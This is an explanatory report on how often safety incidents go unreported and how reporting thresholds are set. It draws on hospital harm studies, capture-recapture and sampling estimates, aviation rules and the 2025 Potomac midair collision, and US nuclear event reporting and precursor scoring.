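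Administrators classified 62% of all events as ones that staff probably had not seen as reportable, often because they saw no error or expected the harm as a side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. If staff had reported all of these, the capture rate would have risen from 14% to 38%, and most of the harm would still have gone unrecorded. Capturing the rest would have required changing what people thought the system was for. These explanations are weaker evidence than the operators' diaries because they came from administrators, not from the staff who had not reported.

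The true capture rate may have been somewhat higher than 14%, because two years had passed before the office asked about the events, and hospitals may have lost reports or withheld them over liability concerns. Which harms should count is also open to dispute. RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?*, a trade commentary on later work by the same office, objects that most of the harms the office counted were well-known side effects of proper treatment, such as pneumonia in a stroke patient who needed a feeding tube. Someone who thinks incident reports should cover only errors will find the low capture rate less alarming, though hospitals that look only for errors may miss harms they could have prevented.

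A newer study of the same kind covers patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) found that care had harmed 25% of them, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) examined which harm events the hospitals had recorded. Hospitals answered questions about 266 events, of which they had captured 94, or 35%. They had missed 49%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, and it was unclear whether they had captured the other 16%. The capture rate was therefore between 35% and 51%.

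The increase from 14% does not show that staff had become more willing to report, because the newer study also counted events that hospitals had found through other surveillance systems. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring flagged 40%. Severe events were again no more likely to be captured than temporary harm. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and found 20% hard to distinguish from the underlying disease. They said that only 8% were events they should have captured.

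Hospitals also failed to pass on events they had captured. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required outside reporting for 15 of the 94 events, and that hospitals had reported five. State rules covered eight of the 15, and hospitals had reported one of those. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. In several cases the hospital had misread the rule. One did not report an infection because staff thought the patient already had it on admission, although it developed more than three days later. Hospitals voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 events (9%), compared with a third of those they were required to report. A legal duty may therefore raise the reporting rate, although the numbers are small and a third is still poor.

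Even a familiar kind of event can go unreported. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay among residents covered by Medicare, according to a September 2025 finding in HHS OIG's list of studies, *Adverse Events*.

Much less research covers why organisations fail to report to regulators than why individuals fail to report to their employers. Etienne (2010), in *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers*, calls the literature remarkably limited and adds a case study of one French chemical plant that focuses on its managers' motivations. A single case can show how a failure to report came about, but it can't show how common such failures are.

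### Observing, recording, sampling and planting

The diary study and the hospital studies both used independent observation. Researchers compiled their own list of events and checked how many the normal system had captured or would have captured. This method directly measures the probability that an event is recorded, but it is expensive, and people may behave differently when they know someone is collecting data.

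Automatic recording produces a similar list without relying on anyone's willingness to report. Suppose a device logs an event whenever a machine exceeds its temperature limit, and it logs 200 in a year. If staff filed reports about 30 of them, the recording probability for that kind of event is 15%. The estimate depends on how well the limit is chosen, and it does not cover failures that leave the temperature unchanged.

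An organisation with too many logs to read can audit a random sample. If it holds 200,000 logs and reviewers find four events in a random 2,000, the estimate for the whole set is 400. The 95% range is wide, from about 110 to 1,020, because four is a small number. If reviewers find no events in *n* randomly chosen logs, a statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the rate at about 3/*n*. For a sample of 2,000, that is 0.15%, so the full set could still contain up to 300 events. Both calculations assume that reviewers recognise every event in the sample.

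Planted test events measure how many failures a monitor detects. If a safety team inserts 50 artificial failures without telling the people who run the monitor, and the monitor catches 40, its detection rate is about 80%, with a 95% range of roughly 67% to 89%. If it also caught 24 real failures in that period, the estimated total is 24 ÷ 0.80 = 30. But artificial failures may be easier to spot than real ones. If the monitor catches only 40% of real failures, the same 24 imply a total of 60. The team can also check whether planted events reach the safety office, to test whether staff report what the monitor shows them.

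### Capture–recapture

None of those methods works well if every available search is incomplete by an unknown amount. Capture–recapture was designed for that situation. Biologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then checking what share of a later catch is marked. With incidents, two separate searches replace the two catches.

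Suppose search A finds 30 events, search B finds 20, and 10 events appear in both. Together the searches have found 40 different events. Search B found 10 of the 30 events that search A had found, or one third. If it also found one third of all events, its 20 finds imply a total of 60. In general, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ events found by the two searches and *m* found by both, the estimate is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60

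The same data fit into a table in which only one cell has to be estimated.

| | Found by B | Missed by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Missed by A | 10 | 20 (estimated) | 30 (estimated) |
| Total | 20 | 40 (estimated) | 60 (estimated) |

The simple formula tends to give too high a total when the numbers are small, and it gives no answer if the searches have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a version that reduces both problems:

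(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1 = 31 × 21 ÷ 11 − 1 ≈ 58

So about 18 events remain unfound. The usual formula gives a standard error of 9.5, so the 95% range for the total runs from about 40, the number of events already found, to 77. An overlap of ten events is too small to estimate the total precisely.

The estimate can also be wrong because the method relies on assumptions that safety records often violate. The most important is that the searches are independent, meaning that finding an event in one search doesn't change the chance of finding it in the other. Suppose 100 events happened. Independent searches that found 30 and 20 of them would have six in common on average (30% of 20). If both searches used the same keywords, they might have ten in common, and the estimate would fall to 30 × 20 / 10 = 60. The searches would have found 40 different events between them, so the analyst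 would think 20 were still missing when the true number was 60. Positive dependence always pushes the estimate down, because it increases the overlap and the formula divides by the overlap.

Searches can be dependent even if the teams never speak to each other. The method assumes that every event has the same chance of being found, but some failures are conspicuous and others subtle. If each search has a 60% chance of finding each of 50 conspicuous events and a 10% chance of finding each of 50 subtle ones, it finds 35 events on average. Both find the same 18 or 19 on average, nearly all of them conspicuous, and the estimate is about 66 instead of 100. Using a random audit as one of the searches avoids this problem, provided that the auditors recognise subtle events when they see them.

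Dependence between the searches can also make the estimate too high. If team B skips files that team A has already marked, the overlap shrinks. With five shared events instead of ten, the estimate would be 120. In safety work the estimate seems more likely to be too low, because clear evidence makes an event easier for everyone to find, so an analyst can often treat it as a rough minimum. One search may also prompt the other. The Philadelphia police found the false tip in their spam only after Anthropic had told them about it, so counting that as an independent find would exaggerate the overlap.

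The population must also be closed, meaning that both searches cover the same set of events. If search B also covered a later month and found ten more events, the formula would give 30 × 30 ÷ 10 = 90, although nothing about the original period had changed. The analyst also has to match records correctly. A user's complaint and a developer's log entry may describe the same event in different words, and each missed match reduces the overlap and raises the estimate.

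An analyst with only two searches cannot test whether they are independent, because estimating the total and the two detection rates uses all three available counts (found by A only, by B only and by both). A third search makes it possible to estimate dependence between pairs of searches, but the analyst still has to assume something about how all three are related.

### Events that no search is built to find

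Suppose the capture–recapture example included another 500 events of a kind that neither search could recognise. The counts would still be 30, 20 and 10, and the estimate would still be 60. Even with more precise statistics, an estimate of this sort covers only events that at least one search had some chance of finding.

The other methods also miss problems that nobody anticipates or recognises. A safety team can plant only the failures it has thought of, and an engineer has to decide in advance what an automatic recorder will measure. Auditors usually look for a list of known problems. Even physicians reading a full medical record may mistake harm caused by treatment for a symptom of the disease.

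An organisation can reduce this blind spot by asking some reviewers to read a random sample without a checklist and note anything they cannot explain. If they find a new kind of failure, engineers can write a search for it and run it on any surviving older logs. Anyone using an estimate of missing events to set a reporting threshold also needs to know which kinds of event the searches could have found.

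## How does aviation decide what must be reported?

Aviation combines legally required reports of certain events, voluntary reports of others, and recorders that log some events whether or not anyone reports them. Each has a different threshold. The January 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan National airport is a good test of this arrangement because the records already contained evidence of the danger.

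### The legal duties

The international standard is Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Annex 13 classes an event as an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, if the aircraft suffers major structural damage, or if it goes missing. A serious incident is one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. Because people can disagree about how probable an accident was, the annex includes a list of examples, such as a near collision that required an avoiding manoeuvre.

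The US rule is Part 830 of the federal transport regulations, which appears in eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*. It requires an aircraft's operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US accident investigator, immediately after any accident. Part 830 uses "incident" for any other occurrence that affects or could affect safety, which would cover a great deal, but operators have to notify the NTSB only of the kinds on a list. These include:

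- an in-flight fire;
- a failure of the flight controls;
- a crew member too ill or injured to do their job;
- the loss of more than half of the cockpit displays;
- an airliner landing on a taxiway.

Crews can identify most of these by observation, without estimating how much harm could have followed. A fire that goes out by itself must be reported just like one that nearly destroys the aircraft, which matters because people tend to treat a harmless outcome as a reason not to report. A few entries depend on degree or judgement. Damage to other people's property counts only above $25,000, and an alarm from the collision-avoidance system counts only if obeying it was necessary to avert "a substantial risk of collision".

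The duty to report under Part 830 begins when an event happens, not when the operator learns of it. That is reasonable for fires and failed controls, which someone on board will usually notice, but it would work badly for failures that nobody notices at the time. The rule also exempts aircraft operated by the armed forces, which matters for the Washington case.

*Service difficulty reports*, a separate US rule in the eCFR, requires charter and commuter operators to report equipment failures. They must report fires in flight, whether the fire-warning system worked, and false fire warnings. The regulator therefore learns about failures of the alarm as well as the aircraft.

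The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 extends to less severe events. A companion regulation lists the occurrences that pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report, grouped by activity. They must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of an occurrence, normally to their employer, which then has 72 hours from learning of it to notify the national authority. People can report events not on the list through a voluntary system. An organisation that identifies a safety risk must send the authority preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days of the original report and, in principle, final results within three months.

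### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Many useful reports describe the reporter's own mistakes, and few people will send such a report to a regulator that can suspend their licence. The US therefore has its space agency, NASA, run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else to report actual or potential safety problems to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

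According to *NASA ASRS Reports* by AOPA, a pilots' association, the FAA set up the programme after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed that people in the system were not sharing information. The crash was TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same high ground after the same misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

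NASA's experts screen each report for hazards and alert the relevant organisations to anything urgent. They then combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details, and code the result for a public database that goes back to 1988. NASA date-stamps the part of the form that carries the reporter's name and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing. The FAA's regulations forbid it from using these reports in enforcement.

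The FAA rewards people who report by waiving sanctions. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still make a finding against the pilot, but it will not impose the fine or suspension. Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a law firm's summary, explains that the violation must have been inadvertent and that the waiver excludes crimes and accidents. The FAA must also have found no other violation by that person in the previous five years.

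To qualify, the person must file within ten days of the violation, or of the date they knew or should have known about it. Martin, a lawyer who advises pilots, notes that an earlier version of the FAA's circular formalised this second starting point. Without it, a pilot who learned of an error on the eleventh day would have little incentive to report it. The words "should have known" also stop people from extending the deadline by ignoring obvious signs.

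NASA warns users of the database that, because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a problem does not show how common the problem is. Boldmethod, a pilot-training company, says the system has received over 1.5 million reports since it opened in April 1976, an average of about 30,000 or more a year.

### Protection and the number of reports

Denmark is the usual example of protection increasing reporting. In 2001 it changed the law so that air traffic controllers could report their own errors confidentially and without punishment. Reports reportedly rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Nearly all of that rise must reflect a higher probability that an incident was recorded, but the same law also made it an offence not to report, so the figures don't separate the effect of protection from that of the duty to report.

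Some critics object that protection shields negligence, because a careless pilot who files a report can escape a suspension that an equally careless pilot who did not file has to serve. According to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the FAA replies that filing indicates a "constructive attitude". That seems generous to a pilot who files only because a controller has already spotted the mistake.

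A better reply is that most reported errors would otherwise have stayed unknown, so the authority gives up few punishments it could have imposed. Protection is also limited. US airlines run a similar scheme for their own employees, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which a committee of managers, union representatives and regulators decides which reports to accept. The program excludes gross negligence, suspected crimes, drug or alcohol use and deliberate falsehoods. It still protects ordinary carelessness, which is a drawback of the policy.

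### Flight-data monitoring

A modern airliner records its speed, height, control positions and much else. In flight-data monitoring, the airline downloads these recordings and uses software to search them for exceedances, which are moments when a value crossed a preset limit. The software will flag a descent that was too steep even if neither pilot noticed it or wanted to mention it. This applies the automatic recording described in the previous section to whole fleets. European rules require flight-data monitoring for larger airliners, while US airlines do it voluntarily.

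Monitoring also misses some events. An airliner's collision-avoidance system gives two levels of warning. A traffic advisory alerts the pilots to a nearby aircraft, and a resolution advisory tells them to climb or descend. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report on the Washington accident, notes that airlines' monitoring programmes capture resolution advisories on nearly all flights but traffic advisories on only about 42%.

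The same investigation provides a rare comparison between what people reported and what machines recorded in one place.

### The collision near Reagan National

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted corridor that follows the river and passes under the approach to that runway. In urgent recommendations issued in March 2025, the NTSB calculated that a helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet might pass only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

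The preliminary report came out on the same day, 11 March, and The Aviationist's *NTSB Issues Preliminary Report on Potomac River Mid-Air Collision* (2025) highlighted the history of near misses around the airport. FlightGlobal reported what became the best-known figure, 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial aircraft and helicopters from October 2021 to December 2024.

That number depends heavily on the definition of "close". It includes every time two aircraft were less than one nautical mile (about 6,000 feet) apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically, which happened in 1.6% of the airport's 944,179 commercial operations. With limits of 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, the count from the same radar data falls to 85, or about one in 11,000 operations. The first count is 179 times the second.

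Many of the 15,214 events may also have been within the rules. Controllers at the airport relied on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The radar data do not show when pilots were doing this. The events therefore cannot all be called near misses, though the NTSB concluded that the heavy reliance on visual separation was itself part of the danger.

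The final report gives figures from several other systems. They cover different periods and areas, so the table shows them as yearly averages for a rough comparison.

| Record | How an event gets in | Airplane–helicopter events a year | Who could see the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army near-miss reports | Personnel choose to report | 0 | Army |
| ASRS | Anyone chooses to report | 0.9 | Public |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Controller must report | 8 | FAA, shared analysis programme |
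| Pilots' ASAP reports | Pilot chooses to report | 18 | Airlines, shared analysis programme |
| Resolution advisories on airliners' recorders | Automatic | 20 | Airlines, shared analysis programme |
| Radar: within 500 feet, on Routes 1 and 4 | Automatic | 67 | FAA's air traffic organisation |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet | Automatic | 4,680 | FAA, shared analysis programme |

Pilots filed about 27 ASAP reports for every 100 encounters within 500 feet. Nobody matched the reports to the encounters, so this ratio is not a recording probability. Some reports probably concern aircraft that were further apart, in which case pilots reported a smaller share of the encounters within 500 feet than the ratio implies. The mandatory system produced fewer reports than the voluntary one, which suggests that a legal duty to report has little effect if the people it covers don't consider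 an event reportable.

The Army's zero is the most misleading entry, because its helicopters did fly too high near the airport. Over 13 months, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the part of Route 4 that includes the collision site exceeded the height limit at least once. Military aircraft made 79% of helicopter flights on the area's routes. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) says the Army did not know about the problem because its helicopters lacked flight-data monitoring. Defence department policy required this monitoring, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to fund it.

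### Who knew what

No organisation outside the FAA could see all the relevant data. PSA had its own pilots' reports and flight data, but not the radar measurements. It also waited three to six months for its data to appear in the shared analysis programme, which pools information from more than 250 participants. The Army did not take part in that programme. The NTSB could request the programme's protected data only for specific accidents, so it could not use them to look for risks before an accident happened.

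Some helicopter crews didn't know they had been in a near miss, because when a helicopter without a collision-avoidance system triggers an alarm in an airliner, only the airliner's crew hears it. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chair's testimony to Congress, describes one helicopter operator that changed its procedures once it learned of its part in such events; it could have changed them sooner if someone had told it.

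The airlines' reporting rules had a gap at the height where this collision happened. PSA required its pilots to report resolution advisories but not traffic advisories. The system does not issue resolution advisories below 900 feet, because a command to descend near the ground could be dangerous. PSA's pilots therefore did not have to report a conflict below that height, and the aircraft collided at 278 feet. A reporting threshold based on an alarm misses any event that occurs when the alarm cannot sound, and the Part 830 entry for near collisions has the same weakness because it also depends on a resolution advisory.

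This also made the airport look better than it was. Aircraft near Reagan National received 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. An official who used that measure to choose airports for closer study would probably have chosen others first.

### No line that forced action

The FAA had a system designed to find risky encounters automatically. It scores each encounter by how close the aircraft are, how close they are likely to get and how fast they are converging, and it sends those past a set score to a human reviewer. Between June 2022 and May 2025, it sent reviewers 874 encounters from the area around the airport. The reviewers classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in that period.

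The reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, but a close pass under visual separation might not break any. They had no objective standard for judging the risk. The FAA defines a near midair collision as an event in which a collision was possible because aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, or in which a pilot reports a collision hazard. An FAA manager told investigators that reviewers could disagree about whether a collision had been possible. Reviewers also didn't normally look for voluntary reports of the same event, which might have changed their minds.

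Reviewing encounters one at a time also hides patterns. Each of the 874 might have looked acceptable alone, even though the total for one stretch of river did not. In 2022 the FAA began a process for analysing groups of encounters, but it stopped after three months to revise the process and had not introduced the revised version nationally when the NTSB finished its report.

Local controllers had seen the pattern without any of this. After a near collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, their working group proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport. The group later asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, saying in part that the term applied to movements on the ground. FAA rules also called for yearly reviews of the chart, but the agency could not produce records of any.

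The reporting system had therefore largely worked, and more reports of the same kind would probably not have helped. It lacked a second threshold, for how many recorded near misses oblige someone to analyse them and either act or explain in writing why not. Suppose the FAA had required a risk review of any helicopter route where aircraft came within 500 feet of each other ten times in a year. At the recorded average of 5.6 such encounters a month, Routes 1 and 4 together would have reached ten in less than two months.

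That number is easy to choose in hindsight. To test it, the FAA would need to know how many other places would also exceed it, which nobody could work out without a standard measure. A threshold for action can also be too low, triggering reviews so often that they soon become a formality. At Reagan National, for example, an automatic conflict alert was audible during 18 of the controllers' transmissions in the half hour before the collision. Homendy cites research estimating that 81–87% of such alerts are a nuisance, and warns that frequent false alarms can dull the response to real ones.

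### What has changed since

The NTSB issued 50 new recommendations in January 2026, and two deal directly with these gaps. It asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition of close-proximity encounters and publish a database of where they happen. It also asked for a process that promptly notifies everyone involved in a near midair collision or a resolution advisory, while the data still exist. Neither would by itself require anyone to act on a cluster, although a public count would make a cluster harder to ignore. The FAA had published a database of near midair collisions but stopped updating it in 2021 during a software change.

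The FAA removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. Newsmax's *House Panels to Consider Sweeping Aviation Safety Reforms* (2026) reports that a year later the agency stopped relying mainly on pilots' eyesight to separate helicopters from airplanes near major airports. Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations* reports that the NTSB found a third of the FAA's replies to its recommendations unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In, equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions.

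Congress has also concentrated on equipment. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but the bill fell one vote short in the House, which then considered its own ALERT Act. *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the NTSB was still urging the two chambers in July to reconcile their versions. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported in November that the chambers had agreed on the equipment but were still negotiating the provisions on military aviation.

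The list of incidents that require immediate notice had not changed since December 2015, according to the version eCFR showed on 13 October 2026. It still requires no notice of a close pass at low altitude if the collision-avoidance system issues no instruction to climb or descend.

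## How does nuclear power decide what must be reported?

A US nuclear plant must report a safety system that would not have worked, even if nobody needed the system at the time and the failure set off no alarm and did no harm. PSA's pilots, by contrast, had no duty to report a conflict close to the ground, because the alarm that triggered the duty could not sound there. After nuclear plants report, the US civilian reactor regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), estimates how likely the most serious of these events were to end in damage to a reactor core.

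### Telephone notices within hours

The rules are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). Section 50.72 covers urgent notices by telephone, and section 50.73 covers written reports. According to NRC training material, reporting is meant to aid emergency response and to apply operating experience to how plants are run.

Both sections apply to the licensee, the company that holds a plant's operating licence. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets three deadlines. The "operating limits" in this table are the plant's Technical Specifications, which are part of its licence.

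| Deadline | Main events that require a call |
|---|---|
| One hour | A declared emergency; a deliberate departure from the operating limits to protect the public |
| Four hours | The start of a shutdown that the operating limits require; an unplanned emergency shutdown of a running reactor; an emergency cooling discharge that happened or should have happened; a safety matter for which the licensee plans a news release |
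| Eight hours | Serious degradation of the plant; the start of certain other safety systems; a condition that could prevent a safety function; the transfer of a contaminated person to hospital; a major loss of emergency communications |

The entry on emergency cooling includes discharges that "should have happened" as well as actual ones. Counting only actual discharges would miss the worst case, in which the plant needed cooling water and the system did not deliver it.

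Licensees must also keep the NRC informed while an event continues. They must immediately report "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", so the lack of an explanation is itself reportable.

### Written reports within 60 days

*Licensee event report system* (eCFR, section 50.73) requires a licensee to send the NRC a written report within 60 days of discovering a reportable event. Before the NRC adopted this rule in 1983, each plant's Technical Specifications defined what was reportable, which made it hard to compare plants.

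The central criterion covers any event or condition that "could have prevented" a safety function, such as shutting down the reactor or removing its heat. Suppose an electrician finds that both of a plant's backup pumps have been wired wrongly for five months. The reactor ran normally throughout and nobody needed the pumps. The licensee must still report the wiring, because neither pump would have started.

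If only one pump was affected, this criterion does not apply, because the other could have done the job. This excludes many single breakdowns, but the licensee must still report the faulty pump if it was out of action for longer than the operating limits allow. The licensee must also report any single cause that disabled two parallel parts of one safety system, or one part in each of several systems. Such a cause is worrying because it can disable backups that look independent in the design.

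Section 50.72 is narrower, requiring an eight-hour call only if the condition could still prevent a safety function when someone discovers it. If a routine repair had corrected the wiring before anyone realised its significance, the licensee would have to file a written report but not make the call. This division seems sensible, because a corrected fault is still useful evidence but doesn't need an urgent response.

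### When the clock starts

The 60-day deadline runs from discovery of the event. In an example from NUREG-1022, the NRC's guidance on both sections, a technician sees a problem that an engineer reviews only later, and the 60 days start when the technician sees it. A licensee therefore cannot gain time by delaying the review, as it could if the 60 days started when someone judged the event material.

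The telephone deadlines are less clear because the hours run from the "occurrence" of an event. If a fault arises in April and the licensee discovers it in June, a literal reading means the licensee has already missed an eight-hour deadline, although in practice it can call only after it learns of the fault.

Both sections cover events discovered up to three years after they occurred, so a failure that nobody noticed at the time can still enter the record. The NRC has kept the three-year limit and the 60-day deadline for newer reactor designs, in a separate provision that eCFR also lists as *Licensee event report system*.

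This is only half of a look-back duty, because neither section requires anyone to search for old events. Most of the searching happens because the operating limits require regular tests of safety equipment. A licensee must also report a missed test, unless it then runs the test and the equipment passes. Without compulsory tests, a reporting duty triggered by discovery would favour licensees that never looked.

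A plant can file a written report before its investigation is complete. The report must give the cause of each failure "if known", how the plant discovered the failure, and any earlier similar events there. An analyst can use the method of discovery to separate failures found in planned tests from those found by accident.

A licensee need not report a breach of an operating limit under that criterion if the NRC relaxed the limit before the licensee discovered the breach. This exception spares licensees paperwork about limits that no longer apply, but the number of reported breaches can also fall because a limit changed.

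### Cutting the number of notices

The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) amended both sections to reduce reports of events with little or no safety significance. It also extended the deadline for written reports from 30 to 60 days.

In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to stop requiring any telephone notices for nonemergency events. NRC staff warned that dropping some of the notices could leave the agency without enough information about significant events and make those events less visible to the public. They also saw room to reduce unnecessary work.

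Furstenau (2024), in *Proposed Rule*, asked the NRC's commissioners to approve a narrower change that would remove six of the notices. These were the eight-hour call about a condition that could prevent a safety function, and the notices about emergency cooling discharges, the start of other safety systems, planned news releases, contaminated patients and lost communications. The staff argued that such events were unimportant to safety, needed no prompt action from the NRC, or could be tracked in other ways.

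The NRC would still usually get a written report on events covered by the three notices about safety systems and cooling, though up to 60 days after discovery. The other three notices have no direct counterpart in section 50.73, so some of the events they cover would appear in neither set of reports unless they met another criterion.

The estimated net saving for the industry and the NRC combined was $3.7 million to $4.7 million over the lifetime of the rule, or about $40,000–50,000 for each of the country's roughly 95 reactors. This is a small gain, so the case for the change depends heavily on the notices having little value. One staff member formally objected that the change would reduce openness and shift work to the NRC's own inspectors. An alternative proposed within the staff was to keep the three notices about safety systems and cooling but allow more than eight hours for them, which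 would have reduced the burden of calling at short notice without adding weeks of delay.

The NRC returned to the subject in September 2026 as part of a much wider revision under Executive Order 14300, which directs the agency to modernise its rules. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists ten changes, including updated requirements for reporting nonemergency events and fewer routine reports and records. The NRC says it wants to remove outdated requirements, add flexibility and base more of its rules on risk. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for what appears to be the final version. The text in force in July 2026 still contained all six notices.

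The 2024 proposal assumed that normal inspections and written reports would keep the NRC well enough informed. The NRC has since begun to cut inspections as well. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) describes a staff plan that could reduce direct inspection hours by 38%, and NRC (2026) announced in March that it had approved a streamlined programme, citing the industry's sustained performance. Each reduction may be reasonable alone, but together they weaken two sources of information that were meant to cover each other's gaps. The good record used to justify them came from years of closer inspection and reporting.

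### How the NRC scores an event

A criterion such as "could have prevented" determines whether an event must be reported to the NRC, but does not measure how dangerous the event was. The Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which the NRC set up in 1979, estimates the danger afterwards. NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors* quotes a statement in the 1983 rule that links the two tasks, which is that event reports would help in "identifying accident precursors".

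Analysts put the event into a computer model of that plant. The model contains event trees, which start with a disturbance such as a power cut and branch according to whether each safety system works. Fault trees combine the failure rates of a system's pumps, valves and switches with the probability of human error to give the probability that the system fails. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged given what went wrong.

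An invented example shows how this works. A plant loses its connection to the grid. It has two diesel generators, each with a 3% chance of failing when needed, and if both fail there is a 2% chance that nobody restores power in time to save the core. The probability of core damage after the power cut is then

0.03 × 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.000018, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁵

Now suppose that generator B was already broken when the power failed. Generator A started and nothing else happened. The analysts treat B as certain to fail, but they leave A's failure probability at 3%, although A actually worked. The conditional probability is

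0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006, or 6 × 10⁻⁴

The broken generator made core damage about 33 times as likely. A real model would also include faults that can disable both generators at once, which would raise both figures. The analysis counts every failure that occurred but gives no credit for the successes. Otherwise, a lucky outcome could make the event look safe, a mistake that Dillon and Tinsley found in people's judgements of near misses.

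Many reported conditions involve no power cut or other disturbance. For these, analysts calculate how much the condition raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If this plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year on average, the broken generator adds 0.03 × (0.0006 − 0.000018), or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, to the yearly probability. The increase is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ over ten days and about 3 × 10⁻⁶ over 60 days.

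The NRC calls an event a precursor if its result is at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand (10⁻³). The broken generator would become a precursor after about three weeks. A longer detection lag therefore raises the result, whereas most severity scales ignore the lag. If nobody knows when a part failed, analysts commonly assume it was broken for half the time since its last successful test. They normally count at most one year, which understates the risk from faults that went unnoticed for longer.

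For disturbances such as unplanned shutdowns, the cut-off is either 10⁻⁶ or the result for a shutdown in which the same plant permanently loses its normal means of removing heat, whichever is higher. This keeps routine shutdowns off the list.

### A windstorm in Iowa

On 10 August 2020, a derecho, a long line of severe windstorms, cut the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa off from the grid. The reactor shut down automatically and both diesel generators started. Debris then clogged a strainer on one of the two lines that carried cooling water to safety equipment, and the staff bypassed the strainer. Grid power returned the next day. Nobody was hurt and the core was undamaged.

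The NRC's analysts treated the loss of grid power as certain, included the trouble with the cooling water, and used the usual failure probabilities for the remaining equipment. The main danger was that the generators would also fail and leave the plant without alternating current. The conditional core damage probability was 8 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 1,250. That is 800 times the cut-off for a precursor and slightly below the cut-off for a significant precursor.

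The wind was outside the plant's control, but the score did not depend on finding fault. By contrast, FAA reviewers looked mainly for broken rules when they examined encounters near Reagan National.

Since 2000 the NRC has typically found between a few and a couple of dozen precursors a year. As of the early 2020s, it had found no significant precursor after 2002. The counts are too small for year-to-year changes to mean much. If the true average were 10, chance alone would often produce a year with 7 or 13. The programme relies mostly on licensees' reports and NRC inspections, so it cannot score a failure that neither licensees nor inspectors have found.

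### Davis-Besse, 1977

The programme exists partly because of a reported event. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a new plant in Ohio built by Babcock & Wilcox. Water was escaping from the reactor, but the instrument the control-room staff relied on showed a rising level, so they concluded that the system was filling up and cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes, they understood what had happened and closed a second valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and its core was unharmed.

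Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC investigated. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote that the company should tell its customers not to cut emergency cooling in such a situation. Colleagues in another department raised questions about his advice, and a year later the company still had not sent it out.

On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The staff saw a similar misleading water level and also cut back the cooling. This reactor was near full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident found that nobody had told other plants how staff should respond to such a failure.

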